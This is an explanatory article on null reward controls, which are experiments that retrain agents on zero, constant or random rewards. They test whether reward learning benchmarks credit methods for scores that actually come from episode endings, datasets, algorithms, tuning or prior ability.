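# Null reward controls: testing whether reward learning benchmarks measure learning

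## Background: learning a reward, and what else can produce a good score

A null reward control is a check on experiments in reward learning, the part of machine learning that infers a goal from human data when nobody can write it as a formula. Researchers usually judge a reward learning method by training an agent on the inferred reward and measuring how well the agent does the task. In a null reward control, they repeat the training with a reward that carries no information about the task (zero, a constant or random numbers), keep everything else the same, and compare the two scores. The check is useful because an agent can do well for reasons unrelated to the inferred reward.

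### Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a conversation with a user. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, called the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in every state. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward over the long run.

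The usual way to make "over the long run" exact appears in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The return from time $t$ is the sum of all later rewards, each one shrunk according to how far off it lies:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. When $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, and when $\gamma$ is close to 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a single reward of 1 at the goal. An agent that reaches the goal in 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps has a return of 0.84, so discounting slightly favours reaching the goal sooner.

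Many tasks come in episodes, which are separate attempts that each start afresh. Some environments have a fixed horizon, meaning that every episode lasts the same number of steps whatever the agent does. Others end an episode early, on success or on failure, under a rule called episode termination. To cover both cases with one formula, the textbook chapter treats an ending as entry into an absorbing state, an imaginary state that the agent never leaves and where every reward is zero. This sets the value of being finished at exactly zero, so the agent's other options are better or worse than being finished depending on whether their value is above or below zero.

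CartPole, a small introductory simulation, shows why this matters. A cart runs along a frictionless track with a pole hinged upright on it, and the agent can push the cart left or right. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, which documents the standard version, an episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart reaches the edge of the track, or after 500 steps. The reward is +1 on every step, even when the pole is leaning at 11 degrees and about to fall. Without discounting, the return is the number of steps the agent lasted. So the reward alone does not distinguish good balancing from bad, and CartPole is a balancing task only because of the rule that ends the episode.

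### Inferring a reward from data

Outside games and textbook problems, a suitable reward function is often hard to write by hand. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that engineers usually have to learn the reward from data even for fitting a peg into a hole from camera images. Reward learning methods therefore use human data, mostly demonstrations and comparisons, to infer either a reward function or a policy suited to it.

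The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is to skip the reward. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action in each recorded state. Its weakness is that small errors lead the agent into states the expert never visited, where the policy has no examples to copy and makes more errors. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be the best available, then trains an agent on that reward. As Murphy notes, infinitely many reward functions meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere is one of them, since it makes all policies, including the expert's, equally good. Practical methods therefore need some further principle to choose among the candidates.

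Adversarial imitation merges the two stages of inverse reinforcement learning into a contest between an agent and a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a state-action pair came from the agent and not from the expert. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known version, GAIL. In each round of training, the agent acts, the discriminator updates on the new behaviour and the demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning step moves the policy towards behaviour with a low $\log D(s,a)$, which the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The discriminator's output therefore serves as a reward, but one that changes as the agent improves. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), if training reaches equilibrium, the discriminator can no longer tell the agent from the expert and outputs 0.5 for every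 pair.

Comparisons suit tasks that people can recognise but not perform. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network $\hat r$ then learned to assign rewards that would account for the answers. The link between rewards and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength and sets the chance that item 1 beats item 2 at $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. For two clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, the strength is the exponential of the total reward over the clip:

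$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Two clips with equal totals give even odds. A lead of 1 gives the clip with the higher total a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert a rating gap into a probability of winning. Fitting the model means adjusting $\hat r$ until it assigns high probability to the answers people gave. Meanwhile the agent trains on the current $\hat r$ and supplies new clips for comparison. Robotics researchers still use this loop, sometimes with a vision-language model instead of a human judge, as in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026). The reward models that developers use to tune chatbots rely on the same formula, but the comparison is between whole answers to a prompt instead of clips.

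The formula depends only on the difference between the two totals, so adding the same amount to the reward of every step doesn't change the result, provided the clips are equally long. Comparisons can therefore establish that one step is better than another, but not whether a typical step earns a positive or a negative reward. Christiano and colleagues chose by convention to rescale their learned rewards to an average of zero. In CartPole, however, the sign determines the best policy, which is to keep the pole up if each step earns +0.1 and to drop it immediately if each step earns −0.1.

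Both kinds of data can also be used for offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed dataset of past behaviour. The agent cannot try new actions in the environment to see what they lead to. An algorithm that relied on its own estimates for untried actions would tend to choose those whose value it overestimated most, so offline algorithms include some form of pessimism, which assigns low value to behaviour the dataset does not cover or otherwise keeps the policy close to the data.

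### The hidden-reward benchmark

A reward learning method is most useful where no true reward exists, which is also where it is hardest to grade. Researchers get around this by borrowing tasks from ordinary reinforcement learning, where a reward comes with the environment. They hide that reward from the method and give it demonstrations or comparisons in exchange. The method infers a reward, an agent trains on it, and only then does the hidden reward, the true reward from here on, come back to score the agent. In symbols, if $\hat r$ is the inferred reward, $\pi_{\hat r}$ the policy that results from training on it and $R$ the true reward, the score is

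$$J_R(\pi_{\hat r}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\hat r}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big]$$

although in practice many benchmarks report the plain total without discounting.

Christiano and colleagues gave the clearest account of the reasoning behind this test. If a person's preferences follow some reward function, an agent that has learned from those preferences should earn nearly as much of that reward as an agent trained on it directly. Hiding a known reward from the first agent makes this comparison possible. It also makes the test easy to run, because a short program can stand in for the person and report whichever of two clips earned more true reward as the preferred one.

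Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method, where a rollout is a recorded run of the policy, and trace its use back to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. They also describe how it can mislead in both directions. A good inferred reward can get a bad score because the reinforcement learning stage failed to optimise it, and most published concern is about this error. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) observes that when rollouts fail, it is often unclear which of the two stages caused the failure. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that nobody knows how much the result depends on incidental choices such as the training algorithm or network architecture.

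The opposite error is a good score for a bad inferred reward. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, an agent can reach three states, A, B and C, and the user prefers them in that order. A method that wrongly learns the order A, C, B will still send the agent to A and pass the test. The mistake shows only when A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. That inferred reward at least has the correct top choice. In a more extreme case, the inferred reward captures none of the user's preferences, but the agent does well in the environment regardless, and the rollout method cannot distinguish this from successful learning.

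Comparing the inferred reward directly with the true one, without training an agent, avoids some of these problems. Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance between reward functions, and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a measure of how closely two rewards agree in ranking trajectories, partly because training policies on its long tasks would be impractical. But direct comparison requires a usable reward function after training. Behavioural cloning never produces one, and a GAIL discriminator at equilibrium gives the same output for every input. For these methods, the agent's score is the main evidence available.

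### Four other sources of a good score

The benchmark scores a trained policy, which depends on more than the inferred reward. It also depends on the environment (including its rule for ending episodes), the learning algorithm, any dataset the algorithm uses, and the initial policy. Any of these four can carry information about the task.

Episode endings are the clearest example of how a method can score well without learning much about the reward. In CartPole, the episode stops when the pole falls, so a constant positive reward per step, whatever its size, makes balancing the best policy. According to the documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward learning algorithms, a method has to learn only one bit there, the sign of the reward. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to climb a hill and the episode ends at the top, so any constant negative reward per step makes reaching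 the top the best policy. A method that gets the sign right, by inference or by luck, will look as if it had learned to balance a pole or drive up a hill from human data. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had already recognised such endings as a hidden source of supervision. How much an ending reveals depends on the task. If a robot hand has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends when the robot topples over, the ending helps it learn to stay upright but provides very little information about how to solve the cube.

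An algorithm can also supply the missing bit itself. GAIL's policy step lowers $\log D$, which means maximising a reward of $-\log D$. Because $D$ lies between 0 and 1, that reward is positive on every step whatever the demonstrations contain, so the algorithm has a built-in survival bonus. Programmers can instead use $\log(1-D)$, which also ranks expert-like behaviour higher but is always negative and so favours a quick finish. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) discusses both tendencies, known as termination bias. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) attribute the problem to implementations that wrongly give terminal states a value of zero, and warn that scores are spuriously high when the bias happens to suit the task. In CartPole, the positive version would tend to balance and the negative version to fall over,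 and a reader of the results might conclude that one was better at learning from demonstrations. This error arises only when episodes can differ in length, because a bonus that is the same on every step favours no policy if all episodes are equally long.

The dataset matters most in offline reinforcement learning. Behavioural cloning could learn to balance from recordings of a skilled CartPole player without any reward, and the pessimism in offline algorithms has a similar effect. Some versions keep the new policy close to the one that collected the data. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, raises its value estimates for actions in the dataset and lowers them for actions its own policy would choose. Both methods influence the policy in this way whatever the reward values are, so if the recorded behaviour was good, a good score may be due more to the recordings than to the reward.

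A good score can also come from what the agent could do before training began. Sutton and Barto advise designers to keep hints about how to do a task out of the reward, and say the initial policy is a better place for them. Prior ability hardly matters in the classic benchmarks, because the agent's network starts from random numbers. A language model, however, starts with a policy learned from an enormous amount of text, including many worked problems like those it will be tested on and perhaps the test questions themselves, a fault known as contamination. In a mathematics benchmark, the answer key serves as the true reward, and a higher score after training can mean that the model has learned to solve new problems or that training has brought out an ability it already had. The second case is like a CartPole agent that could already balance the pole on most attempts and needed only to become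 a little more consistent.

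## What a null reward control is and what its result can show

Medical researchers have a similar problem, because many patients recover whether or not a drug works. According to the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), a control group's one major purpose is to separate outcomes caused by the treatment from those with other causes, such as the natural course of the disease or the patients' expectations. Control patients should come from the same population as the treated patients, be studied over the same period, and differ only in the treatment. A placebo, such as a pill without the drug, makes this possible. In a null reward control, the uninformative reward corresponds to the placebo and the agent to the patient.

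What counts as a placebo depends on the theory being tested. *Psychotherapy and Placebos* summarises the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's account, which divides treatments into characteristic features, which produce the cure according to the theory, and incidental ones. In amoxicillin, the antibiotic formula is characteristic, while the pill's colour, bulking agent and price are incidental. The characteristic feature of a learned reward is its information about the behaviour people wanted. Its sign, average size and noisiness are incidental, although each can change what an agent does. A good null reward removes the information about the wanted behaviour and keeps the incidental features close to those of the learned reward.

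Epidemiologists often can't give anyone a placebo, so they look for an effect where none should exist, a check called a negative control. To test whether a flu vaccine only appears to work because healthier people choose to have it, they might check whether vaccinated people also have fewer accidents. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a negative control. The two things compared must have no causal link, and the comparison must be open to the same biases as the original one. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers, of which only 4.3% explained why they expected the second condition to hold. Political scientists and economists use a closely related check, the placebo test, which *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes as a search for an association that should be absent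 if the study's assumptions hold.

Because of the second condition, an agent that acts at random is a poor substitute for a null reward control. It has not been trained, so its score doesn't include any help from the learning algorithm, the dataset or the episode endings.

### Control tasks for probes

The closest precedent in machine learning concerns probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. A probe might predict each word's part of speech. If it succeeds, the activations may encode parts of speech, or the probe may have learned the task from its own training labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. A probe can do this only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity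 is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26 points. The two were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the linear probe's result was much better evidence about the activations. The control could also reverse a ranking. In ELMo, an early language model, linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

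Hewitt and Liang graded the control probe on the random tags, which measures the probe's capacity to memorise. In a null reward control, by contrast, researchers train the agent on an uninformative reward but grade it on the true one, which measures how much of the task the agent can do without any information from the reward.

Later work questioned how much a random control rules out. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that random tags make the task unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a probe with 74.48% accuracy on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of those tested, although other evidence suggested otherwise. The paper traced the contradiction to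 an assumption that randomness stops the activations from contributing to the control score. Null rewards need the same scrutiny, since an agent can learn to balance in CartPole even from a constant reward.

A more selective control keeps one known cue and destroys the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning would lead a model to the right answer when inserted into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. The control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. With human preferences, shuffling only among pairs of answers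 with the same difference in length would preserve any preference for long answers and remove other cues.

### The null rewards

The simplest null reward is zero on every step. It gives every policy the same return, so any skill the agent shows must come from its initial policy, the environment, the dataset or other parts of the algorithm, such as pessimism or a bonus for varied behaviour.

Like a zero reward, a constant positive or negative reward doesn't rank one state above another. Its sign matters when episodes can end early, but with a fixed horizon it is equivalent to zero in principle.

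A constant reward may have no effect on a language model. Many developers train models on automatically checked answers, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common RLVR algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a question and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that if all rewards in a group are equal, no answer has an advantage. A model trained on a constant reward therefore does not change, apart from the effect of any extra terms in the objective. The null reward has to vary between answers to show what the training process does by itself.

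An untrained reward network has the same architecture as the learned reward model but keeps its random initial weights. This removes the human data but keeps the output range, the scaling and any formula applied afterwards, which can matter a lot. In GAIL, for example, an untrained discriminator outputs about 0.5 for every state-action pair. The reward $-\log D$ is then about +0.69 per step, and the alternative $\log(1-D)$ is about −0.69, so the same untrained network can act as a positive or a negative constant reward depending on the formula.

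Fresh noise gives the agent a new random reward at every step. This removes any lasting pattern that the agent could learn to exploit, but the rewards still have an average. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) drew random rewards uniformly from 0 to 1. These average 0.5, so in expectation they amount to a positive constant. Noise centred on zero avoids this. In offline training, however, each recorded step keeps the random reward it received at the start, so a large network could memorise the rewards.

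A fixed random function assigns each state a random reward once and never changes it. The rewards have no deliberate connection to the task, but the agent can still learn where they are high and pursue them. Its behaviour will be purposeful and aimed at an arbitrary target, which may resemble the real task by luck. A result from one such function is weak evidence, so researchers need to average over several. An untrained network is a smooth version of a fixed random function, in which similar states usually get similar rewards.

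Shuffled preference labels test more of the method than the other nulls do, because the reward model is still fully trained. Researchers keep the pairs of clips but randomly choose which clip in each pair is labeled the winner. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best prediction is then a 50% chance for every pair, which requires all clips to have the same total reward. If the clips are equally long, any constant reward per step meets this requirement, and the labels don't determine its sign. With few labels, the model may instead fit chance patterns, as it might with few real labels.

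A negated reward carries as much information as the true reward, so it is not null. If the true reward $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the negated reward is $1-C$, and anyone who saw the negated rewards could work out the whole answer key. Li and colleagues used negated rewards alongside zero and random ones as "wrong" rewards, and recommended testing offline algorithms on all of them, partly to measure bias in the dataset. But results with negated rewards mean something different from results with zero or random ones. A high score on a negated reward shows that something else in the experiment is strong enough to overcome a misleading reward. A low score may only show that the agent followed the misleading reward, and leaves open how it would have done with no information.

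### Reading the result

The learned score (the true reward earned by the agent trained on the inferred reward) and the null score can each be high or low, which gives four cases.

| | Null score low | Null score high |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned score high** | The learned reward contributed something that the null reward lacked. | The agent needed no task information to do well, so the benchmark gives no reason to credit the method. |
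| **Learned score low** | Reward inference or reinforcement learning failed. Training on the true reward helps to show which. | The learned reward made the agent worse than no information would have, or made training unstable. |

When both scores are high, the method may still have learned the right reward, but the benchmark can't show it. The FDA guidance discusses the same problem in trials that test whether a new drug is about as good as an established one. Finding similar results for the two drugs is evidence that the new one works only if the trial could have told an effective drug from an ineffective one. In the hidden-reward benchmark, the true reward corresponds to the established drug, and matching its score isn't evidence of learning if a null reward does equally well.

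A low null score is necessary but not sufficient for a benchmark to count as evidence of learning. Suppose a method infers a reward of +0.3 for every step in CartPole. Its agent balances the pole for the full 500 steps, while an agent trained on zero reward drops it early. Despite the large gap, the method has learned only that the reward is positive. An agent trained on a positive constant would also have reached 500 steps, so where episode lengths vary, researchers should run constants of both signs and compare the method with the best null. Even a method that beats every null may have learned a reward that works only in this environment, like the one in Gleave and colleagues' example that ranks the user's least favourite state second.

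A low null score can also result from influences that cancel out. In an offline version of CartPole, recordings of a skilled player might steer the agent towards balancing the pole while a constant negative reward steers it towards dropping the pole. The mediocre score would hide how much the recordings help a method with a positive reward. In *Negative controls*, Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) give the same warning about epidemiology, where opposing biases can produce a reassuring null result.

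### The null-adjusted share

To compare benchmarks, it helps to put the scores on a common scale. Let $L$ be the learned score, $N$ the null score and $T$ the score of an agent trained directly on the true reward. The null-adjusted share is

$$S = \frac{L-N}{T-N}$$

A share of 0 means the method did no better than the null reward, and a share of 1 means it did as well as the true reward. If $L=80$, $N=60$ and $T=90$, the method reaches 89% of the true-reward score, but its null-adjusted share is 20/30, or 67%. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) rescale scores in a similar way in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, setting 0 at the score of a random policy and 1 at the demonstrator's. The null-adjusted share raises the zero point from a random policy's score to the score that training achieves with an uninformative reward.

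The share becomes unstable when $T$ and $N$ are close, because a small error in any of the three scores is divided by a small number. If the errors are independent, with standard errors $\sigma_L$, $\sigma_N$ and $\sigma_T$, the standard error of the share is roughly

$$\sigma_S \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_L^2 + (1-S)^2\sigma_N^2 + S^2\sigma_T^2}}{|T-N|}$$

If the share is 67% and its numerator and denominator each have a standard error of 3 points, the uncertainty in the share is about 12 percentage points when the denominator is 30 points. When the denominator is 3 points, the uncertainty is 125 percentage points, which makes the share useless.

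The share's denominator, $T-N$, can also be negative. Li and colleagues found cases where agents trained on wrong rewards outperformed those trained on the true one. If $T=90$, $N=92$ and $L=88$, the share is 2, which looks excellent even though $L$ is the lowest of the three scores. When the denominator is small or negative, the plain difference $L-N$ is more informative. The share also doesn't measure how much of the score is due to learning, because an agent may learn a skill from the reward that it could also have learned from the episode endings.

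### Why a random reward carries no answers

Mao and colleagues proved a theorem that makes the idea of an uninformative reward precise. They had in mind language models whose answers are marked right or wrong by a checker. Suppose each reward is a coin flip, independent of the question, the answer and everything earlier in training, and no other training decision uses the checker. Then replacing the checker with any other does not change the probability of any possible training run.

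For the proof, let $H_t$ be everything the training program has stored before step $t$, including the model's weights. Let $X_t$ be the question, $R_t$ the coin-flip reward and $U_t$ the other random numbers used in that step. The model's answer $Y_t$ and the program's next state are then

$$Y_t = f(H_t, X_t, U_t), \qquad H_{t+1} = g(H_t, X_t, Y_t, R_t, U_t)$$

where $f$ is the procedure for generating an answer and $g$ the procedure for updating the model. Neither involves the checker.

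1. Imagine two training runs with different checkers but the same starting model, questions, coin flips and other random numbers.
2. If the runs are identical up to step $t$, they produce the same answer, because all the inputs to $f$ are the same.
3. They also receive the same reward, because it comes from the same coin flip. All the inputs to $g$ are therefore the same, and the runs remain identical after the step.
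4. The runs were identical at the start, so they are identical at every step.
5. The questions and random numbers are equally likely under either checker, so every training run is equally likely too.

If a developer running a null reward control swapped the answer key for one that marks every right answer wrong, training would still produce the same models with the same probabilities, and only their grades would change. In the notation of information theory, $I(R_t; C_t \mid H_t, X_t) = 0$, where $C_t$ records whether the answer was correct. This means that the reward $R_t$ gives no information about correctness, given $H_t$ and $X_t$.

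The rewards must be independent of the answers, and an even split between 0 and 1 doesn't guarantee that. If a model gets half its answers right, giving a reward of 1 only for correct answers produces the same split as a fair coin, but the rewards still show which answers are correct. The rest of the training process must also be independent of the checker. In MountainCar, for example, a coin-flip reward would carry no information about success, but the model could still get that information from episodes ending when the car reaches the goal.

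The theorem allows for a model to improve by learning from the questions and from its own answers, and Mao and colleagues found that some models improved greatly on random rewards. The theorem establishes that the reward gave those models no information about which answers were right.

### Leaks through tuning and selection

Researchers often use the true reward during training in ways that their description of the algorithm leaves out. They may try several learning rates and keep the best, stop training when the score peaks, or report the most successful of several runs. Each of these choices depends on the true reward, so the theorem no longer applies to the final result, even if every training reward was set by a coin flip.

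Mao and colleagues also proved that choosing one of $N$ finished runs conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information, or three bits for eight runs. This does not limit the gain in score, since a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of eight runs will on average be about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The limit also does not cover earlier choices, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge. They did 1,224 exploratory runs before their main experiments, and these informed their choice of learning rate and another setting.

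Hussenot and colleagues studied the problem in imitation learning, where researchers commonly choose settings by the true reward even though the method is supposed to have no access to it. The team trained more than 10,000 agents with three methods in nine simulated environments. They then simulated a researcher who tries 25 combinations of settings and keeps the best agent, judged either by the true reward or by a substitute available in practice. With selection by the true reward, all three methods matched or beat the demonstrator almost everywhere. Behavioural cloning clearly beat the demonstrator at turning a pen in a robot hand, and the team attributed this to selection because the method only tries to copy the demonstrator. Selecting by a substitute instead sharply lowered the scores of all three methods on the four robot-hand tasks.

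Early stopping adds many more candidates. Hussenot and colleagues evaluated each agent 20 times during training, so a researcher with 25 agents could choose among 500 versions, and that choice could carry up to nine bits of information. The best substitute for the true reward compared the states the agent visited with those in the demonstrations. Agents whose method and settings were both chosen this way performed about as well as the demonstrator in both groups of environments, so researchers can often tune imitation methods without the true reward.

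### Budgets, seeds and intervals

If researchers tune by the true reward, the null reward needs the same tuning budget. Otherwise the learned reward has more chances to score well by luck, and the gap between the scores partly reflects the extra tuning. There are two fair ways to run the comparison. Using the learned reward's settings for both shows what the learned reward contributed to that experiment. Tuning the null reward separately, with an equal number of trials, shows how well an agent could do on the benchmark without task information.

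Runs with correct and null rewards should also share all other settings. When Mao and colleagues compared correct and random rewards, they also changed the weight of an extra term in the objective from 0 to 0.01, so the reward was not the only difference. Their arithmetic experiments used four runs per model for correct rewards and eight for random ones, which gives random rewards an advantage in any comparison of best scores. The FDA guidance recommends blinding partly because knowing who received the drug can influence decisions about which results to include. Reward researchers can guard against this by deciding in advance when to stop and how to handle failed runs.

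Training runs use different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and other random choices, so their results can vary widely. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, eight random-reward runs began at 13.5% accuracy and finished anywhere from 2.5% to 77.5%. The sample size is therefore the number of runs, which is eight even if each model is tested on 200 questions. If none of eight runs succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate still extends to 37%.

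Running the learned and null rewards on the same seeds gives a difference for each seed, and the average difference needs a confidence interval. If the average is 4 points over eight seeds, with a standard deviation of 6, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 9, so the method may have contributed nothing or quite a lot. A permutation test calculates how often a difference at least this large would arise if the sign of each seed's difference were random. With five seeds there are only 32 combinations of signs, so even if the learned reward scores higher on all five, the two-sided p-value is 6.25%, the smallest possible, and misses the usual 5% threshold.

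Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide beforehand what they will count as a null result. For a reward benchmark, researchers could set a margin of 5 points. The method and the null reward would then count as equivalent only if the whole interval for the difference between their scores lay between −5 and 5 points.

### Comparing rewards directly and retraining elsewhere

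A null reward control shows whether an agent needed information from the reward, but not whether the learned reward is correct. EPIC, a distance between reward functions introduced by Gleave and colleagues, addresses the second question. Comparing rewards is difficult because they can look different and still favour the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is favoured, and neither does potential shaping, which gives each state $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a long run these additions cancel, except for an amount that depends only on the starting state.

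EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form that removes shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters inside the brackets stand for randomly chosen states and actions. Raising $\Phi(s)$ lowers the first term and raises the average by the same amount, so the change disappears, and the same happens with $\Phi(s')$. The method then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance:

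$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, and a negated reward has a distance of 1. A random reward unrelated to the true one has a correlation near 0 and a distance of about 0.71, so a learned reward has to score lower than that. A constant reward's correlation with any other reward is undefined, so its distance is too. When the true reward only marks whether the agent has reached a goal, the comparison becomes an ordinary correlation, as *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows for rewards from a model that matches images to text.

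Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards limits how much true reward an agent loses by optimising the learned one, even in an environment with different dynamics. The guarantee requires a sample that covers the transitions good policies would make. In environments where episodes can end, the sample should include the absorbing state. Without it, adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the EPIC distance, although it can reverse the best policy in CartPole.

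A large distance doesn't guarantee a bad score. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does, so all policies earn the same. A null reward control would show that a benchmark using this environment doesn't measure reward learning, because the null, learned and true-reward scores would be equal.

Researchers can test a learned reward by freezing it, changing the starting states, the dynamics or the rule for ending episodes, and seeing how a new agent trained on it behaves. In Gleave and colleagues' three-state example, making the best state unreachable would expose the wrong ranking. Giving every episode the same length, instead of letting some end early, similarly reveals a reward that had only the right sign. Like EPIC, the test needs a reward that still works after training. It also needs a new null score, because agents trained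 on a null reward may do well in the changed environment for some other reason.

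## Theory: why a constant reward becomes an instruction when episodes can end early

Where episodes can end early, a constant reward influences an agent because the payments stop when the episode does. Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps, and the agent receives a reward of $c$ on each of them and zero afterwards. Its return from the start is

$$G = c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1} c$$

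Subtracting $\gamma G$ from $G$ cancels almost everything on the right and leaves $(1-\gamma)G = c(1-\gamma^T)$, so

$$G = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

The fraction grows with $T$, so the best policy keeps the episode going as long as possible if $c$ is positive and ends it at the first opportunity if $c$ is negative. Under a fixed horizon, $T$ is the same for every policy, so all policies earn the same return, whatever the value of $c$.

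With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 1$, an episode of 100 steps has a return of 63.4 and one of 1,000 steps has a return of almost exactly 100. With $c = -1$, the returns are −63.4 and −100, so the shorter episode has the higher return. The effect persists in long episodes despite discounting, because the agent chooses an action at every step and each choice depends on the return from that point on. With $c = 1$, a second thousand steps would add only 0.004 to the return at the start. At step 999, however, an action that ends the episode earns no further reward, while one that keeps it going for another thousand steps adds about 99 to the return from that step.

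A constant reward favors some policies over others because the reward changes from $c$ to zero when the episode ends. If the absorbing state also gave a reward of $c$ at every step, every policy would have the same return, $c/(1-\gamma)$.

Training code can add endings that the task itself doesn't have. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) describes a common add-on for Atari games that ends the training episode whenever the player loses a life. A positive constant reward then favors policies that avoid losing lives. The implementation documented there also treats running out of time as a true ending, with no future reward counted after it. If every episode has the same length, all policies still earn the same total reward. But a network whose input doesn't include the elapsed time may learn lower values for states the agent usually reaches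 late in an episode, and this can steer it away from them.

### Random rewards with a positive average

Fresh noise has the same expected effect as a constant. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be a random reward with mean $m$, independent of the agent's actions and of everything that happened earlier. By the time the environment draws $\varepsilon_t$, earlier events have settled whether the episode is still running. The expected contribution of step $t$ is therefore $\gamma^t m$ times the probability that the episode has lasted that long, and adding up the steps gives

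$$\mathbb{E}[G] = m\,\frac{1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]}{1-\gamma}$$

A constant reward of $m$ gives exactly the same result.

Li and colleagues' random rewards between 0 and 1 have a mean of $m = 0.5$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected return is 31.7 for an episode of 100 steps and 50.0 for one of 1,000. This gap of 18 points is much larger than the noise in each return, which has a standard deviation of about 2. When episodes can end early, such a reward is therefore a survival bonus that an agent could detect by comparing two episodes.

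Drawing rewards from between −1 and 0 turns the bonus into a penalty. If the noise is centred on zero, the agent can't gain by choosing when to stop, because it sees each reward only after acting and the next one is as likely to be negative as positive.

### What a zero reward does to the learner

A zero reward makes all policies equally good, but it doesn't guarantee that training leaves the policy alone. Policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly, make each action more or less likely according to its estimated advantage $\hat A$, meaning how much better it turned out than expected:

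$$\Delta\theta \propto \hat A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The expectation usually comes from a second network, $V$, which predicts the return from each state. If the reward were always zero and $V$ correctly predicted zero everywhere, all advantages would be zero and the policy would not change. But $V$ starts with random weights. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) puts the typical noise in its initial output at about 0.01. The simplest estimate of an advantage is $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, so even when $r = 0$ the agent learns from small, meaningless advantages.

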